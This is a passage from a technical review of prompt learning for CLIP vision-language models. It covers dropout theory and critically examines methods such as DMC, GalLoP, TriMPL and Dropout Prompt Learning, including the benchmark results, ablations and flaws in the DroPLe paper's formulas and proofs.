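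Averaged over eleven datasets and three seeds, DMC raised the HM from MERGETUNE's 76.45 to 77.23 when starting from CoOp, and from 76.43 to 76.76 when starting from KgCoOp. It improved nine datasets when starting from CoOp and eight when starting from KgCoOp. The largest gain was 2.30 on EuroSAT, where DMC's standard deviation between seeds was 3.65. The strength of the gradient conflict did not predict the gain (the correlation over the eight pairs was −0.05), which counts against the idea that this conflict limits a single prompt.

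MERGETUNE is also an easy baseline to beat. The DMC experiments evaluated MERGETUNE's final prompt but chose DMC's best checkpoint by validation accuracy on base classes, which may account for some of the gain. Continued training with MERGETUNE had also made KgCoOp worse. The original KgCoOp of 2023 scores 76.71 when the HM is averaged over datasets, as it is here, so DMC improved on it by only 0.05. PromptSRC, which anchors prompts in both encoders instead of using a single prompt of four text vectors, had already reached 79.77 by the same calculation.

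DMC's performance still depends mostly on the anchor. In an ablation on four datasets, MERGETUNE averaged 81.48 and DMC 81.95. Without R, DMC fell to 78.07, because both prompts then converged to nearly the same specialised solution. The prediction anchor on the specialisation prompt added 0.11. In another test, a single CoOp prompt with 16 vectors, twice as many parameters as DMC, scored 1.07 to 5.07 points lower than DMC. This rules out size alone as the explanation for DMC's higher scores, but the CoOp prompt had no anchor, so the test does not compare one anchored prompt with two.

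Choosing the mixing proportion raises the validation problem again. A user without labelled images of novel classes would naturally choose it by accuracy on base classes. On Flowers102, this method selected the specialisation prompt alone, which gave an HM 7.19 points below that of the best choice. The value of 20 per cent came from results on Flowers102 and Caltech101, including results on novel classes. It transferred well to eight other datasets, averaging 0.18 points below the best choice.

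DMC was only partly effective on MMA, a method that trains small adapter modules inside CLIP instead of prompts. It raised MERGETUNE's HM from 72.58 to 73.16, still below the 79.87 published for MMA alone. The two sets of adapters also ended up nearly identical, so mixing their classifiers could change little. The average cosine similarity between their text features was 0.996, compared with 0.628 for DMC on CoOp and 0.704 on KgCoOp.

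On Flowers102, making the generalisation adapter ten times stronger lowered the similarity to 0.95 and raised the HM from 76.37 to 79.18. At a hundred times the original strength, the similarity fell to 0.78, but the adapter overfitted the base classes and the HM dropped to 73.78. The best HM from these settings was still more than six points below the published MMA result on that dataset, 85.48.

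## Dropout applied to prompts

Dropout removes random parts of the model at every training step, so the model cannot do well by relying on one exact combination of parts. Unlike anchoring, it gives the learned prompt no target to stay close to. Dropout was designed for networks with thousands of units, trained from scratch, whereas a prompt may consist of only four vectors.

### The mask and the rescaling

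Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, introduced dropout for ordinary neural networks, in which a unit is a single number that one layer passes to the next. With a dropout rate of p, it works as follows:

1. For each training example, draw a random mask, which is a number mᵢ for every unit i that equals 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise.
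2. Multiply the output of each unit by mᵢ/(1 − p).
3. Compute the loss and its gradient with the units that remain, and update the weights.
4. At test time, use the full network, with no mask and no rescaling.

Dividing by 1 − p keeps the average output the same. With p = 0.5, a unit whose output is 3 passes on 0 half the time and 6 the other half, which averages to the 3 the next layer receives at test time. The 2012 version did not scale the remaining outputs during training and instead halved the outgoing weights at test time, which has the same effect on average.

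On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the best published result for a standard network was 160 errors on 10,000 test images. Dropping half the hidden units, together with a limit on the size of the weights, reduced this to about 130. Dropping a fifth of the input pixels as well reduced it to about 110.

### Two explanations of why it works

One explanation is that dropout stops units from relying on one another. In ordinary training, the gradient for each unit depends on all the others, so a unit can end up correcting its neighbours' mistakes. Such combinations, which Hinton and colleagues call co-adaptations, fit the training images but often fail on new ones. Dropout removes units at random during training, so each unit has to be useful in many different combinations.

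In *Dropout* (2014), Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues looked for this effect in small networks trained to reconstruct MNIST digits. Single units showed no recognisable pattern without dropout, while many detected edges, strokes or spots with it. But the two networks had similar errors on test images, so the comparison shows that dropout changes the features without showing that this change improves generalisation.

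The other explanation is that dropout averages the predictions of many networks. A network with n units has 2ⁿ possible masks, each of which leaves a different thinned network. Training draws at random from these networks, which share their weights, and the full network at test time approximates the average of their predictions. With a single hidden layer and a softmax output, the full network gives exactly the geometric mean of those predictions, rescaled to add up to one. In deeper networks this is only an approximation, though it seems to be a good one. On MNIST, Srivastava and colleagues had to average about 50 sampled networks to match one pass through the full network.

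*An empirical analysis of dropout* (2013) tried to distinguish between the two explanations by comparing a single dropout network with ensembles of independently trained networks, each with one fixed mask and its own resampling of the data. The results supported the idea that shared weights, which an ordinary ensemble lacks, contribute to dropout's effect.

### The noise that dropout adds

The effect on a linear score is easy to calculate. Suppose the score s is the sum of contributions a₁ to aₙ, one from each unit. With dropout it becomes

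s̃ = Σᵢ aᵢ mᵢ / (1 − p).

The mask mᵢ has variance p(1 − p), so mᵢ/(1 − p) has variance p(1 − p)/(1 − p)² = p/(1 − p). Since the masks are independent, the variances add up:

Var(s̃) = p/(1 − p) · Σᵢ aᵢ².

If the contributions are 4, 3, 2 and 1, the average score stays at 10 and the sum of squares is 16 + 9 + 4 + 1 = 30. At a dropout rate of 0.5, p/(1 − p) is 1, so the variance is 30. At a rate of 0.1, it is 1/9, so the variance is 3.3. Four equal contributions of 2.5 would give the same average score, with a variance of 25 at a rate of 0.5. Contributions of 20, −10, 0 and 0 would also add up to 10, but the variance at that rate would be 500. The 20 and the −10 resemble co-adapted units, since either one without the other gives a badly wrong score.

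The variance acts as a penalty on the training loss. If the loss is the squared error for a target y, its average over the masks is

E(y − s̃)² = (y − s)² + Var(s̃).

On average, training with dropout is therefore the same as training without it and adding a penalty on the squared contributions. For a classifier with two classes, Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, derived an approximate penalty of

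½ q(1 − q) Var(s̃),

where q is the predicted probability of one class. This penalty does not depend on the correct label, and it shrinks as the prediction becomes more confident.

The approximation is good when many units make small contributions, and poor when a few units produce a confident prediction. For example, if four units contribute 4, 3, 2 and 1, for a total score of 10, and the dropout rate is 0.5, the formula gives a penalty of only 0.0007. Averaging over all sixteen masks gives 0.053, nearly eighty times as much. More than four fifths of that comes from the one mask that deletes every unit, which leaves a probability of one half. Wager and colleagues noted that their formula underestimates the penalty for very confident predictions, and *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout* (2014) argues that the true penalty does not shrink at all as confidence grows.

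Dropout can also do better than an ordinary penalty on squared weights when useful features are rare. Wager and colleagues simulated features that were each active in 4 per cent of examples. On examples where some of these features were active, dropout reached 73 per cent accuracy, compared with 66 per cent for the ordinary penalty. A shared prompt is unlikely to benefit in this way, because its vectors are present in every example.

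### Why a prompt is not a linear score

The derivation assumes that deleting one contribution leaves the others unchanged, which is not true in a transformer. In an attention layer, each token's output is a weighted average over the tokens it attends to, with softmax weights that sum to one. Suppose two prompt vectors have weights of 0.6 and 0.2 and the class name has 0.2 (invented numbers). Removing the first vector from the sequence raises the class name's weight to 0.5, which more than doubles its contribution even though the class name was not masked.

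Setting the vector to zero differs from removing it, because CLIP adds a position vector to every token. The encoder still receives an input at that position and gives it some attention. Rescaling whole vectors by 1/(1 − p) doesn't work as intended either, because CLIP normalises each token before attention, which partly undoes the scaling.

These changes then pass through twelve layers. Srivastava and colleagues warn that the assumptions behind such penalties become weaker with each added layer and that the results do not apply directly to deep networks. For a prompt, the variance formula is at best a rough guide. It suggests more noise at higher dropout rates and for prompts that depend heavily on one or two vectors.

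Drawing a new mask for every image, as in the original method, would slow training in the same way as CoCoOp's image-dependent prompts. Using one mask for a whole batch avoids this slowdown. The same deletion then shifts all the class vectors, and the softmax cancels any part of that shift that changes every class's score equally.

### Choosing what to drop

In a prompt, "unit" can mean several things. Dropout can zero single coordinates of a prompt vector, delete entire vectors, or leave out whole prompts when the method learns more than one. It can also act on the ordinary word and image tokens. The number of units differs greatly between these options:

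| What dropout deletes | Typical number | Chance that all vanish at a rate of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of four prompt vectors | 2,048 | practically none |
| Vectors of a short prompt | 4 | 1 in 16 |
| Vectors of a long prompt | 16 | 1 in 65,536 |
| Whole prompts in a set | 4 | 1 in 16 |
| Image patches (ViT-B/16) | 196 | practically none |

With four vectors and a rate of 0.5, dropout removes the whole prompt in one of every sixteen training steps on average. The prompt receives no gradient in those steps, but this does less damage than in the linear example, because the class name remains and CLIP can classify fairly well with that alone. A more serious problem may be that all four vectors are present in only one step of sixteen, although the model always uses all four at test time. A rate of 0.1 leaves the prompt intact in 66 per cent of steps, but it adds much less noise and so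 regularises less.

Dropout works best when units are redundant, so that the rest can make up for a missing one, and short prompts have little redundancy. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) compared prompts of zero to eight vectors on nine datasets. No length was best on all of them, but one to three vectors worked best on several. On one of these, the model scored 5.9 with eight vectors and 27.6 with none. If one vector is best, dropout can only delete the whole prompt or nothing. The best length also depended on where the vectors went in the input, and on aerial images, scores for one placement kept improving up to eight vectors.

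Evidence from language models is consistent with this. *SuperPos-Prompt* (2024) suggests that dropout may constrain a prompt of ten vectors too much, since having so few vectors already limits what training can do. The dropout rate also matters when dropout is applied to the small trained matrices that LoRA adds to a model. In *LoRA Dropout as a Sparsity Regularizer for Overfitting Control* (2024), accuracy on a language task rose with the rate and then fell.

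The best dropout rate for a prompt is unclear from the classic experiments. Srivastava and colleagues often found it best to drop half of the hidden units but only a fifth of the inputs, and a prompt is an input. They also found that dropout gave no improvement when they trained a large network on only 100 or 500 images of digits, because the network could memorise so few images despite the noise. Yet on a genetics dataset with 2,932 training examples, dropout scored 567 on a measure of prediction quality, compared with 440 for a network with early stopping. A small training set alone therefore does not show whether dropout will help, and neither experiment combined a small training set with a small number of parameters, as few-shot prompt tuning does.

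Dropping individual coordinates avoids losing the whole prompt, because each vector has many of them. However, a vector with half its coordinates set to zero and the rest doubled may be unlike anything the text encoder processed during CLIP's training. Dropping word tokens can remove the only information about the class, as when "beagle" is deleted from "a photo of a beagle". Image patches are safer to drop, since neighbouring patches often show much the same thing.

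### GalLoP: dropping whole prompts

*GalLoP* (Lafon, Ramzi and colleagues, 2024) is the clearest test of dropping learned prompts. It learns four "global" prompts, which are compared with CLIP's feature vector for the whole image, and four "local" prompts, which are compared with the features of individual patches. Each prompt has four vectors, initialised from "A photo of a". For each class, the first local prompt uses only the 10 best-matching patches, and this number rises to 40 for the fourth. A trainable linear layer adjusts the patch features, because CLIP's training aligned only the whole-image features with text.

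Prompt dropout applies to the global prompts. Their loss for an image x with label y is

L(x, y) = Σᵢ δᵢ(x) L_ce(x, y; Pᵢ),

where Pᵢ is the i-th global prompt, L_ce its cross-entropy, and δᵢ(x) is 0 with probability r and 1 otherwise. The rate r is 75 per cent. In practice Lafon and colleagues keep exactly one of the four prompts for each image, so no image loses them all. At test time, GalLoP averages the similarities from all the prompts. This form of dropout is cheap, because the text encoder processes each prompt once per batch and the mask only selects which losses count.

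Lafon and colleagues varied the number of global prompts on ImageNet with sixteen shots. Accuracy rose as they added prompts only when they used dropout. Without it, six prompts scored lower than one.

The complete method averaged 84.4 per cent on the eleven datasets with all classes in training, compared with 82.9 for PromptSRC. Most of its advantage on ImageNet comes from combining global and local prompts. The global prompts alone, trained with dropout, reached 72.0 per cent, only 0.6 points above a single CoOp prompt. The complete method reached 75.1.

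For domain generalisation, Lafon and colleagues trained on ImageNet and tested on its four variants. They compared GalLoP with a version of PromptSRC designed for this test:

| Method | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Sketch | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Average of the four variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 71.7 | 64.6 | 47.9 | 49.9 | 75.1 | 59.4 |
| PromptSRC | 71.3 | 64.4 | 49.6 | 50.9 | 77.8 | 60.7 |
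| GalLoP | 75.1 | 67.5 | 49.5 | 50.3 | 77.8 | 61.3 |

GalLoP's lead over PromptSRC comes entirely from ImageNetV2, the variant most like ImageNet, where it scored 3.1 points higher. It was slightly behind on sketches and on the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A. Its lead seems to reflect better ImageNet classification more than greater robustness to new image styles.

The global prompts account for most of GalLoP's performance on the variants. On their own they averaged 60.4, compared with 59.2 for one CoOp prompt in the same experiments, while the local prompts alone averaged 54.1, below zero-shot CLIP. But the global prompts differ from CoOp in number as well as in using dropout, so the gain may not come from dropout alone. The comparison with and without dropout covers only ImageNet accuracy, and there is no base-to-novel test of GalLoP, so it is unknown whether prompt dropout protects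 accuracy on novel classes.

### Regularisation or different prompts?

One classic explanation of dropout is that it prevents co-adaptation, in which units learn to correct one another's mistakes. This can't explain dropout's effect on GalLoP's global prompts, which cannot co-adapt even without dropout because each has its own cross-entropy loss and a gradient that doesn't depend on the other prompts.

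Averaging is a better explanation. Averaging the similarities before the softmax gives the geometric mean of the prompts' predictions, rescaled to add up to one. Suppose there are two classes, and two prompts give the correct one probabilities of 90 and 50 per cent. The odds are 9 to 1 and 1 to 1, their geometric mean is 3 to 1, and the combined probability is 75 per cent. Without the rescaling, it would be only 67 per cent. Hinton and colleagues state the general rule that the combined prediction gives the correct answer a higher log probability than the individual predictions do on average, unless they all agree.

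Combining identical prompts gains nothing. As Lafon and colleagues point out, prompts that start from the same words and train on the same images with the same loss will stay identical. Prompt dropout sends different images to each prompt, so the prompts become different, which explains why extra prompts help only with dropout. This does not explain why six prompts without dropout did worse than one, since averaging six identical prompts would leave the accuracy unchanged. That drop may just be variation between runs.

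*Multi-Prompt with Depth Partitioned Cross-Modal Learning* (2023) also treats lack of diversity as the main obstacle to learning several prompts, but addresses it by connecting each prompt to different layers of the image encoder instead of using dropout.

Prompt dropout may still provide some ordinary regularisation, because it reduces the training each prompt receives. Over 50 epochs on ImageNet, each prompt is trained on each image about 12 times instead of 50. The published loss has no factor of 1/(1 − r) to compensate, so each prompt's average gradient is also a quarter of what it would be without dropout. This resembles a lower learning rate or a shorter schedule, and shorter training helped CoOp on novel classes. Each prompt's gradient is noisier too, since it comes from about 32 of the 128 images in a batch.

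Lafon and colleagues also penalised similarity between the prompts' text features to increase diversity further, but accuracy did not improve. This is only weak evidence against the averaging explanation, because they added the penalty on top of dropout, when the prompts already differed. They also computed it without class names, so it could push the prompts' features apart without making their predictions differ in a useful way.

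A more direct test would train four prompts without dropout from different random starting points. If they did as well as GalLoP's global prompts, the benefit would come from having different prompts. Training a single prompt on a random quarter of each batch would show how much comes from weaker, noisier training. For now, I attribute most of the gain to diversity, but the experiments do not separate its effect from that of the weaker, noisier training.

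### Other ways of masking prompts and images

TriMPL (Liu et al., 2024) also masks whole prompts at random during training, with the aim that any subset of the prompts can classify accurately. This aim implies that the remaining prompts make a joint prediction. If they do, the prompts could come to rely on one another, and masking could prevent that, as in the classic account of dropout.

Cui and colleagues report that TriMPL reached 74.77 accuracy on novel classes and an HM of 78.30, which implies about 82.2 on base classes. TriMPL beat KgCoOp on both base and novel classes and zero-shot CLIP by about half a point on novel classes, but its HM was 1.67 points below PromptSRC's. In cross-dataset transfer, it averaged 66.27, almost the same as MaPLe's 66.30. These scores do not isolate the effect of masking, because TriMPL also mixes features of handwritten prompts into each learned prompt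 at several stages of the text encoder. This mixing resembles an anchor, and anchors alone can produce gains of this size on novel classes.

Other methods leave the learned prompts intact and mask the image. *Adaptive Multi-Modality Prompt Learning* (2023) samples random patch masks from probabilities it learns for each class. *DiSa* (2025) uses the frozen model to find the patches least relevant to the text and hides a random selection of them from the prompted model. The frozen model still receives the full image, and training pulls the two models' features together. Masking makes this anchoring harder, because the prompted model has to match CLIP's full-image features from only part of the image.

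Dropout can also be applied to the units of the frozen model. *Clip-Tuning* (2022), a method for language models, applies several fixed dropout masks to the frozen network and scores each candidate prompt with all the resulting subnetworks. Even a very short prompt stays intact, and a prompt that suits only one exact configuration of the network scores poorly. *Dropout Prompt Learning* (2025) returns to dropping tokens, but sets each token's dropout rate according to its importance.

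## Dropout guided by token importance

Random token dropout can delete the class name. *Dropout Prompt Learning* (December 2025; AAAI 2026) tries to avoid this by giving important tokens a lower chance of deletion. Its method, DroPLe, averaged 86.12 per cent accuracy on base classes and 78.44 on novel ones, for an HM of 82.10, about two points above PromptSRC. In the same experiments, uniform dropout, which deletes every token with equal probability, lowered accuracy on both base and novel classes.

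DroPLe learns prompts of four vectors in nine layers of the text encoder and six layers of the image encoder, and applies dropout in six layers. It also adds 16 learned tokens to the text input to give dropout more tokens to act on. Dropout can delete prompt vectors, image patches and the words of the class name, but not the summary token of each encoder, whose output represents the whole image or text.

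### Three measures of importance

Write A_h[j, k] for the attention weight that token j gives token k in head h of a transformer layer, and H for the number of heads. DroPLe computes two scores from these weights:

S_self(j) = (1/H) Σ_h max over k ≠ j of A_h[j, k],

S_cls(j) = (1/H) Σ_h A_h[summary, j].

S_cls is the attention that token j receives from the summary token, a natural measure of importance. S_self is the largest attention weight that token j gives to any other token, excluding the summary token, so it measures how narrowly token j focuses its attention. A patch of empty sky that attends mainly to one neighbouring patch would score highly on S_self.

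The third score, S_cross, is meant to measure how much a token matters for matching images with text. Two linear projections map the image tokens and the text tokens into a shared space of d dimensions. DroPLe then introduces 64 learnable vectors called bridge tokens, which attend to the tokens of each encoder separately. If E holds the bridge tokens and X the projected tokens of one encoder, the attention weights are

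softmax(E Xᵀ / √d),

and S_cross(j) is the largest weight that any bridge token gives token j.

The bridge tokens are meant to save computation. They don't do so for one image (201 tokens, including the prompt) and one text (77 positions), because comparing every image token with every text token takes 201 × 77 = 15,477 comparisons, while using the 64 bridge tokens takes 64 × (201 + 77) = 17,792. With 50 class names, the direct method takes about 774,000 comparisons and the bridge tokens reduce this to about 259,000.

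With this shortcut, however, S_cross never compares an image with a text. The score of an image patch depends only on the image, the projection and the bridge tokens, so a patch that shows part of a car gets the same score whether the class name is "car" or "tree". *Dropout Prompt Learning* states in its appendix that S_cross protects car patches when the text mentions a car, but under this formula the text has no effect on a patch's score.

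It is also unclear how the bridge tokens are trained. A random yes-or-no draw decides whether to delete a token, and ordinary gradients do not pass through it. As printed, the algorithm in the appendix updates only the prompts, so the bridge tokens would keep their starting values.

### From importance to a drop probability

DroPLe averages the three scores and rescales the result to a normalised importance Î between 0 and 1. The probability of dropping token j is

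pⱼ = p_max − Îⱼ (p_max − p_min),

with p_min = 0.1 and p_max = 0.5. A token of importance 0.25 therefore has a drop probability of 0.5 − 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.4. The least important token has a probability of 0.5 and the most important 0.1.

Averaging the scores before rescaling them could let one dominate. The summary token divides a total weight of one among about 200 image tokens, so S_cls averages about 0.005. S_self is a maximum and will usually be larger and vary more, so it may largely determine the order of the tokens.

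The chance of deletion also accumulates over layers. If tokens kept the same importance in all six layers, the most important token would avoid deletion in 53 per cent of training steps (0.9⁶), a token of importance 0.25 in 5 per cent, and the least important in 1.6 per cent. Deletion in a later layer probably does less harm, because the summary token has already collected some information from the deleted token.

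### A penalty on what dropout changes

Deleting tokens changes the features that come out of the encoder. An anchor like PromptSRC's would penalise any such change, whereas DroPLe penalises only changes that affect the classification. Let zᵈ be the features with dropout and zᵒ the original features. DroPLe defines a residual zʳ by

zᵈ = λzᵒ + (1 − λ)zʳ, so that zʳ = (zᵈ − λzᵒ) / (1 − λ),

with λ between 0 and 1. It then classifies the image residual using the frozen model's class vectors wₖ and the usual softmax, which gives probabilities pₖ. The penalty is

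L_RE = Σₖ pₖ log pₖ.

This penalty is the negative entropy of the class probabilities, so it is lowest when every class has the same probability. DroPLe computes a similar penalty for the text features and adds both to the cross-entropy loss.

The idea comes from *Order-preserving Consistency Regularization for Domain Adaptation and Generalization* (Jing, Zhen and colleagues, 2023), which compared an image's features before and after changes such as blurring and altered colours. On PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, its penalty raised a small network's accuracy on unfamiliar styles from 80.6 to 85.5 per cent. Accuracy was only 82.2 per cent when the two sets of features were forced to match.

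The assumption that the residual should carry no class information is weaker for dropout than for blurring an image, because a blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog, but deleting the word "beagle" from a prompt changes its meaning.

If the penalty reaches its minimum, zʳ has the same similarity with every class vector. For any two classes j and k it follows that

zᵈ·wₖ − zᵈ·wⱼ = λ(zᵒ·wₖ − zᵒ·wⱼ).

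For positive λ, the features with dropout then rank the classes exactly as the original features do. If zᵒ comes from the frozen model, the penalty therefore anchors the ranking to CLIP's, including its mistakes. The main text of *Dropout Prompt Learning* takes zᵒ from the frozen model, but the algorithm in the appendix computes it with the learned prompts and no dropout. In that case, the penalty only pushes the prompted model to rank the classes the same way with and without dropout.

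### The schedule for λ

The value of λ changes during training. At step t of T, the printed formula is

λ = λ₀ [1 − (1 + 10t/T)^(3/4)],

with λ₀ = 0.1. At t = 0 this gives 0, and at the end of training it gives 0.1 × (1 − 6.04), or about −0.50. The formula therefore leaves the required range as soon as training starts, and λ falls although the accompanying text describes it as rising. With λ = −0.50, the residual is two-thirds zᵈ plus one-third zᵒ, which is an average of the two rather than a difference. A fully satisfied penalty would then reverse the original ranking of the classes.

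*Dropout Prompt Learning* cites Jing and colleagues for this schedule, and their exponent is −0.75. *Dropout Prompt Learning* probably omits the minus sign by mistake, although its AAAI version omits it too. With the minus sign, λ rises from 0 to 0.083.

Even the corrected values are a problem for the idea behind the penalty. At λ = 0.083, the residual is 1.09zᵈ − 0.09zᵒ, so it consists almost entirely of the features with dropout rather than what dropout changed. By the equation above, a fully satisfied penalty would shrink the gaps between class scores to a twelfth of their original size, for example from 0.05 to 0.004. The cross-entropy favours wider gaps, so in practice the penalty mostly discourages confident predictions. This may well be useful, since CoOp is overconfident on novel classes, but an ordinary confidence penalty might do the same without a residual.

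Varying λ₀ from 0.05 to 0.4 made little difference, with HMs between 81.92 and 82.10. Jing and colleagues used values from 0.1 to 0.8, depending on the task.

### Uniform dropout lowered accuracy

The main ablation averages over eleven datasets, with sixteen shots:

| Version | Base accuracy (%) | Novel accuracy (%) | HM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 83.82 | 75.50 | 79.44 |
| Uniform token dropout, rate 0.3 | 83.44 | 74.53 | 78.73 |
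| Uniform token dropout, rate 0.5 | 82.71 | 73.45 | 77.81 |
| DropBlock | 82.63 | 73.75 | 77.94 |
| Importance-weighted dropout | 85.34 | 77.38 | 81.17 |
| With the entropy penalty as well | 86.12 | 78.44 | 82.10 |

In *Dropout Prompt Learning*, DropBlock deletes three consecutive tokens at a time. All three rows of results for uniform dropout and DropBlock show losses, although the paper describes their effect as "limited gains". At a rate of 0.5, uniform dropout lowered accuracy by 1.11 points on base classes and 2.05 on novel ones.

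Accuracy fell more on novel classes than on base classes, which suggests that deleting tokens damaged the match between images and class names. If dropout had reduced overfitting by fitting the task less closely, novel accuracy would have risen while base accuracy fell. Jing and colleagues had a similar result with the original DropBlock, which deletes regions of an image network's features. It lowered accuracy on PACS from 80.6 to 79.2.

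The version without dropout has an anchor like KgCoOp's, which probably leaves less overfitting for dropout to prevent. Uniform dropout might therefore do better with plain CoOp. A lower rate might also be harmless, since HM fell by 0.71 at a rate of 0.3 and by 1.63 at 0.5. The experiments did not test a uniform rate of 0.1.

The appendix to *Dropout Prompt Learning* also adapts three older methods that vary the drop probability. The first uses gradients to measure importance, the second groups tokens by how densely their features cluster, and the third learns the probabilities. Their HMs were 79.25, 78.89 and 79.09, all better than uniform dropout at 0.5 but slightly worse than no dropout. The appendix compares them with DroPLe's 82.10, which includes the entropy penalty, but the fairer comparison is with its 81.17 without the penalty.

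Of the seven ways of dropping tokens, only importance-weighted dropout improved on using no dropout. It contributed 1.73 of the total gain of 2.66, and the entropy penalty contributed the other 0.93. Replacing the entropy penalty with PromptSRC's feature and prediction anchors gave 81.46, which is 0.64 lower than with the penalty.

### Where DroPLe leads and where it does not

DroPLe had the highest HM on all eleven datasets in a comparison with six other methods. On six of the datasets, including ImageNet, textures and satellite images, it led the next-best method by less than a quarter of a point, and the tables do not include variation between random seeds. Its clearest win was on aircraft, where it scored 43.75 and TAC scored 40.86. TAC, a 2025 method, also had the second-best average (81.24).

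In the domain generalisation test, *Dropout Prompt Learning* reports an average of 61.05 for DroPLe, ahead of ProMetaR (60.77) and PromptSRC (60.65). On ImageNet-R, DroPLe scored 77.59, behind three other methods that scored between 77.80 and 77.90. Uniform dropout averaged 59.46.

The comparison with GalLoP is less secure, because DroPLe reran GalLoP and got lower scores than GalLoP's own paper reports (71.14 against 75.1 on ImageNet, and an average of 60.53 against 61.3 on the variants). By GalLoP's own figures, GalLoP has the higher average and DroPLe leads only on sketches and ImageNet-A. The claim that dropping tokens generalises better than dropping whole prompts therefore depends on which GalLoP figures one uses.

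Adding DroPLe to existing methods gives a cleaner comparison. It raised CoOp's average accuracy on the ImageNet variants from 59.28 to 60.32 and MaPLe's from 60.28 to 60.77, but CoOp's accuracy on ImageNet itself fell slightly, from 71.51 to 71.32.

In cross-dataset transfer, DroPLe averaged 67.28 on the ten other datasets, compared with 67.00 for CoPrompt and 65.12 for zero-shot CLIP. It had the best score on five of the ten. On textures, it scored 47.45, compared with 50.20 for TAP, a method that uses descriptions from a language model. DroPLe also trailed the best method on flowers, food, scenes and human actions.

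The last test uses long-tailed training data, in which some base classes have many more images than others. *Efficient and Long-Tailed Generalization for Pre-trained Vision-Language Model* (2024) introduced the protocol along with a method called Candle. The protocol removes training images so that class sizes fall exponentially, and an imbalance ratio of 10 means the largest class has ten times as many images as the smallest. At this ratio, *Dropout Prompt Learning* reports a higher HM for DroPLe than for Candle and three other methods, but it gives exact figures only for EuroSAT, where DroPLe scored 80.2, up 4.6 points from a baseline of 75.6. Candle's published HM on EuroSAT is 80.51, so if the two figures measure the same thing, DroPLe does not lead on that dataset.

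The chart also includes LFA, which may have been at a disadvantage because it cannot use a loss that corrects for class sizes. *Efficient and Long-Tailed Generalization for Pre-trained Vision-Language Model* left LFA out of its own imbalanced tests for this reason.

### Does the randomness cause the gain?

Importance-weighted dropout chooses which tokens to delete differently from uniform dropout, and it also adds bridge tokens and two projections. If the shared space had 512 dimensions (an assumed figure), the projections alone would have about 655,000 weights, 80 times as many as a 16-vector CoOp prompt. The 16 extra text tokens may also help by themselves.

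Some results suggest that the added parts don't explain the whole gain. S_self and S_cls use attention weights that the encoder computes anyway. With these two scores and the entropy penalty, the HM was 81.14, which is 1.70 above the version without dropout. Adding S_cross, which requires the bridge tokens, contributed the remaining 0.96. The number of bridge tokens made little difference, as the HM was 81.90 with 16 and 82.12 with 128. But no run used the entropy penalty without dropout, so the penalty may account for much of the 1.70.

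The amount of dropout also hardly mattered. Drop probabilities from 0 to 0.4 gave an HM of 81.96, and probabilities from 0.2 to 0.7 gave 81.81. With uniform dropout, by contrast, raising the rate from 0.3 to 0.5 cost nearly a full point. One reading is that the importance scores make dropout safe at any of these rates. Another is that dropout contributes little and the gain comes from elsewhere. Four further runs would help decide between them:

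- Set every drop probability to zero and keep the extra text tokens and the entropy penalty. This would measure what those two contribute without dropout.
- Multiply each token by 1 − pⱼ instead of deleting it with probability pⱼ. The scores, the parameters and the average input would stay the same, so any difference in accuracy would come from chance.
- Compute the drop probabilities as usual, then shuffle them among the tokens. This keeps the amount of randomness and removes the guidance.
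- Use uniform dropout with the same average rate as the weighted version, and with the same extra tokens.

The run that multiplies tokens by 1 − pⱼ is the most important, because it separates the effect of weighting tokens from that of deleting them at random. If it also reached 81.17, DroPLe would be better described as token weighting than as dropout.

Yang, Deng and colleagues, in *AD-DROP* (2022), ran comparable controls on language models and arrived at the opposite rule to DroPLe, which protects important tokens. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to recognise paraphrases and dropped 30 per cent of the attention links between tokens. They ranked the links by attribution, which is how strongly the output responds to a small change in a link. Dropping low-attribution links made the model fit the training data faster and do worse on validation data. Dropping high-attribution links slowed the fitting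 and reduced overfitting, so their method drops those.

The two rules may both be right for their own settings. Yang and colleagues alternated epochs with and without dropout, and they trained all the model's weights, which can adjust when an important link is missing. CLIP's encoders are frozen, so they cannot adjust in this way. In the language experiments, dropping links at random still gave about 70 per cent of the average gain over four tasks, for both RoBERTa and BERT, so most of the benefit did not depend on which links were dropped. With prompts, uniform dropping did harm, so all of the benefit would have to come from the importance scores.

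### The theoretical claims

Proposition 1, in the appendix to *Dropout Prompt Learning*, states that importance-weighted dropout has a Rademacher complexity no higher than uniform dropout's, and therefore a tighter bound on the gap between training and test error. The proof uses earlier bounds that grow with each layer's sum of retention probabilities, qⱼ = 1 − pⱼ. For uniform dropout over N tokens with retention probability q, this sum is Nq. DroPLe's retention probabilities lie between 0.5 and 0.9.

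The proof then assumes that uniform dropout uses a q of about 0.9, the highest value in DroPLe's range, on the grounds that uniform dropout needs a high q to preserve accuracy. The conclusion follows almost immediately from that assumption, since no token in the weighted version can have a retention probability above 0.9. But the experiments used uniform dropout with q = 0.5 and q = 0.7. For 200 tokens and q = 0.5, the retention probabilities sum to 100 under uniform dropout and to at least 100 under weighted dropout, so the same argument would favour uniform dropout. At q = 0.7, the weighted sum is lower only if the average importance is below one half.

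An intermediate step also wrongly treats 0.5 as the maximum retention probability of an unimportant token, when it is the minimum. For example, a token of importance 0.25 has a retention probability of 0.6. The proof also assumes that the two methods have comparable weights, which ignores the bridge tokens and projections, and it compares upper bounds on complexity rather than the complexities themselves. The AAAI version no longer mentions the proposition.

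Theorem 2 concerns the entropy penalty. It claims to guarantee that the changes dropout makes contain no information about the class. The argument uses the identity

I(Y; zʳ) = H(Y) − H(Y | zʳ),

where Y is the true label, H is entropy and I is mutual information, which measures how much zʳ reveals about Y. Since H(Y) is fixed, raising H(Y | zʳ) lowers the mutual information. The identity is correct, but L_RE does not contain H(Y | zʳ). It contains the entropy of the softmax that CLIP's class vectors produce from zʳ, which measures CLIP's uncertainty and not how well the true label can be predicted.

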